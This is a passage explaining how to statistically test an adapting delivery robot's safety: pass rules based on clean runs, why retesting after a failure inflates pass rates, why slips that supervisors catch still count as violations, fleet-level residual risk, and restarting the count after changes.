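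This rule rejects many good methods. A method that breaks the limit in only 1% of runs has a 45% chance of failing the test. The operator might therefore want to extend a failed test to 93 runs, since one violation in 93 runs supports the same 5% bound. But if a method can pass either the original test or the extended one, a method that breaks the limit in 5% of runs passes 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%. The operator should choose one of the two tests beforehand. Repeating a failed test without changing the method is worse, because a method with a 5% violation rate would have a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

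Supervisors can also hide failures during a test. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that supervised tests bound the failure rate with supervision, while the operator needs to know the rate without it. If a staff member catches a slipping robot, testers should count that as a violation, because nobody will be there to catch it on the street.

Risk remains even after a supervised stage with no violations. If 5% of runs contain a violation, and 20 robots adapt once each after release, there is a 64% chance of at least one violation. The limited release therefore restricts where the robots go and how fast they move. Its 299 clean runs lower the bound on the share of runs with a violation to 1%. Before the wider release, the operator has to decide whether that bound is acceptable given the size of the fleet and the kind of harm, and may also need legal approval.

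A new leg motor, a software update or a harsher winter can make earlier safety evidence outdated. Zhou and colleagues recommend rechecking old safety labels against current dynamics and sensors. For the delivery robot, that means restarting the count of clean runs after any change that could affect how it falls.
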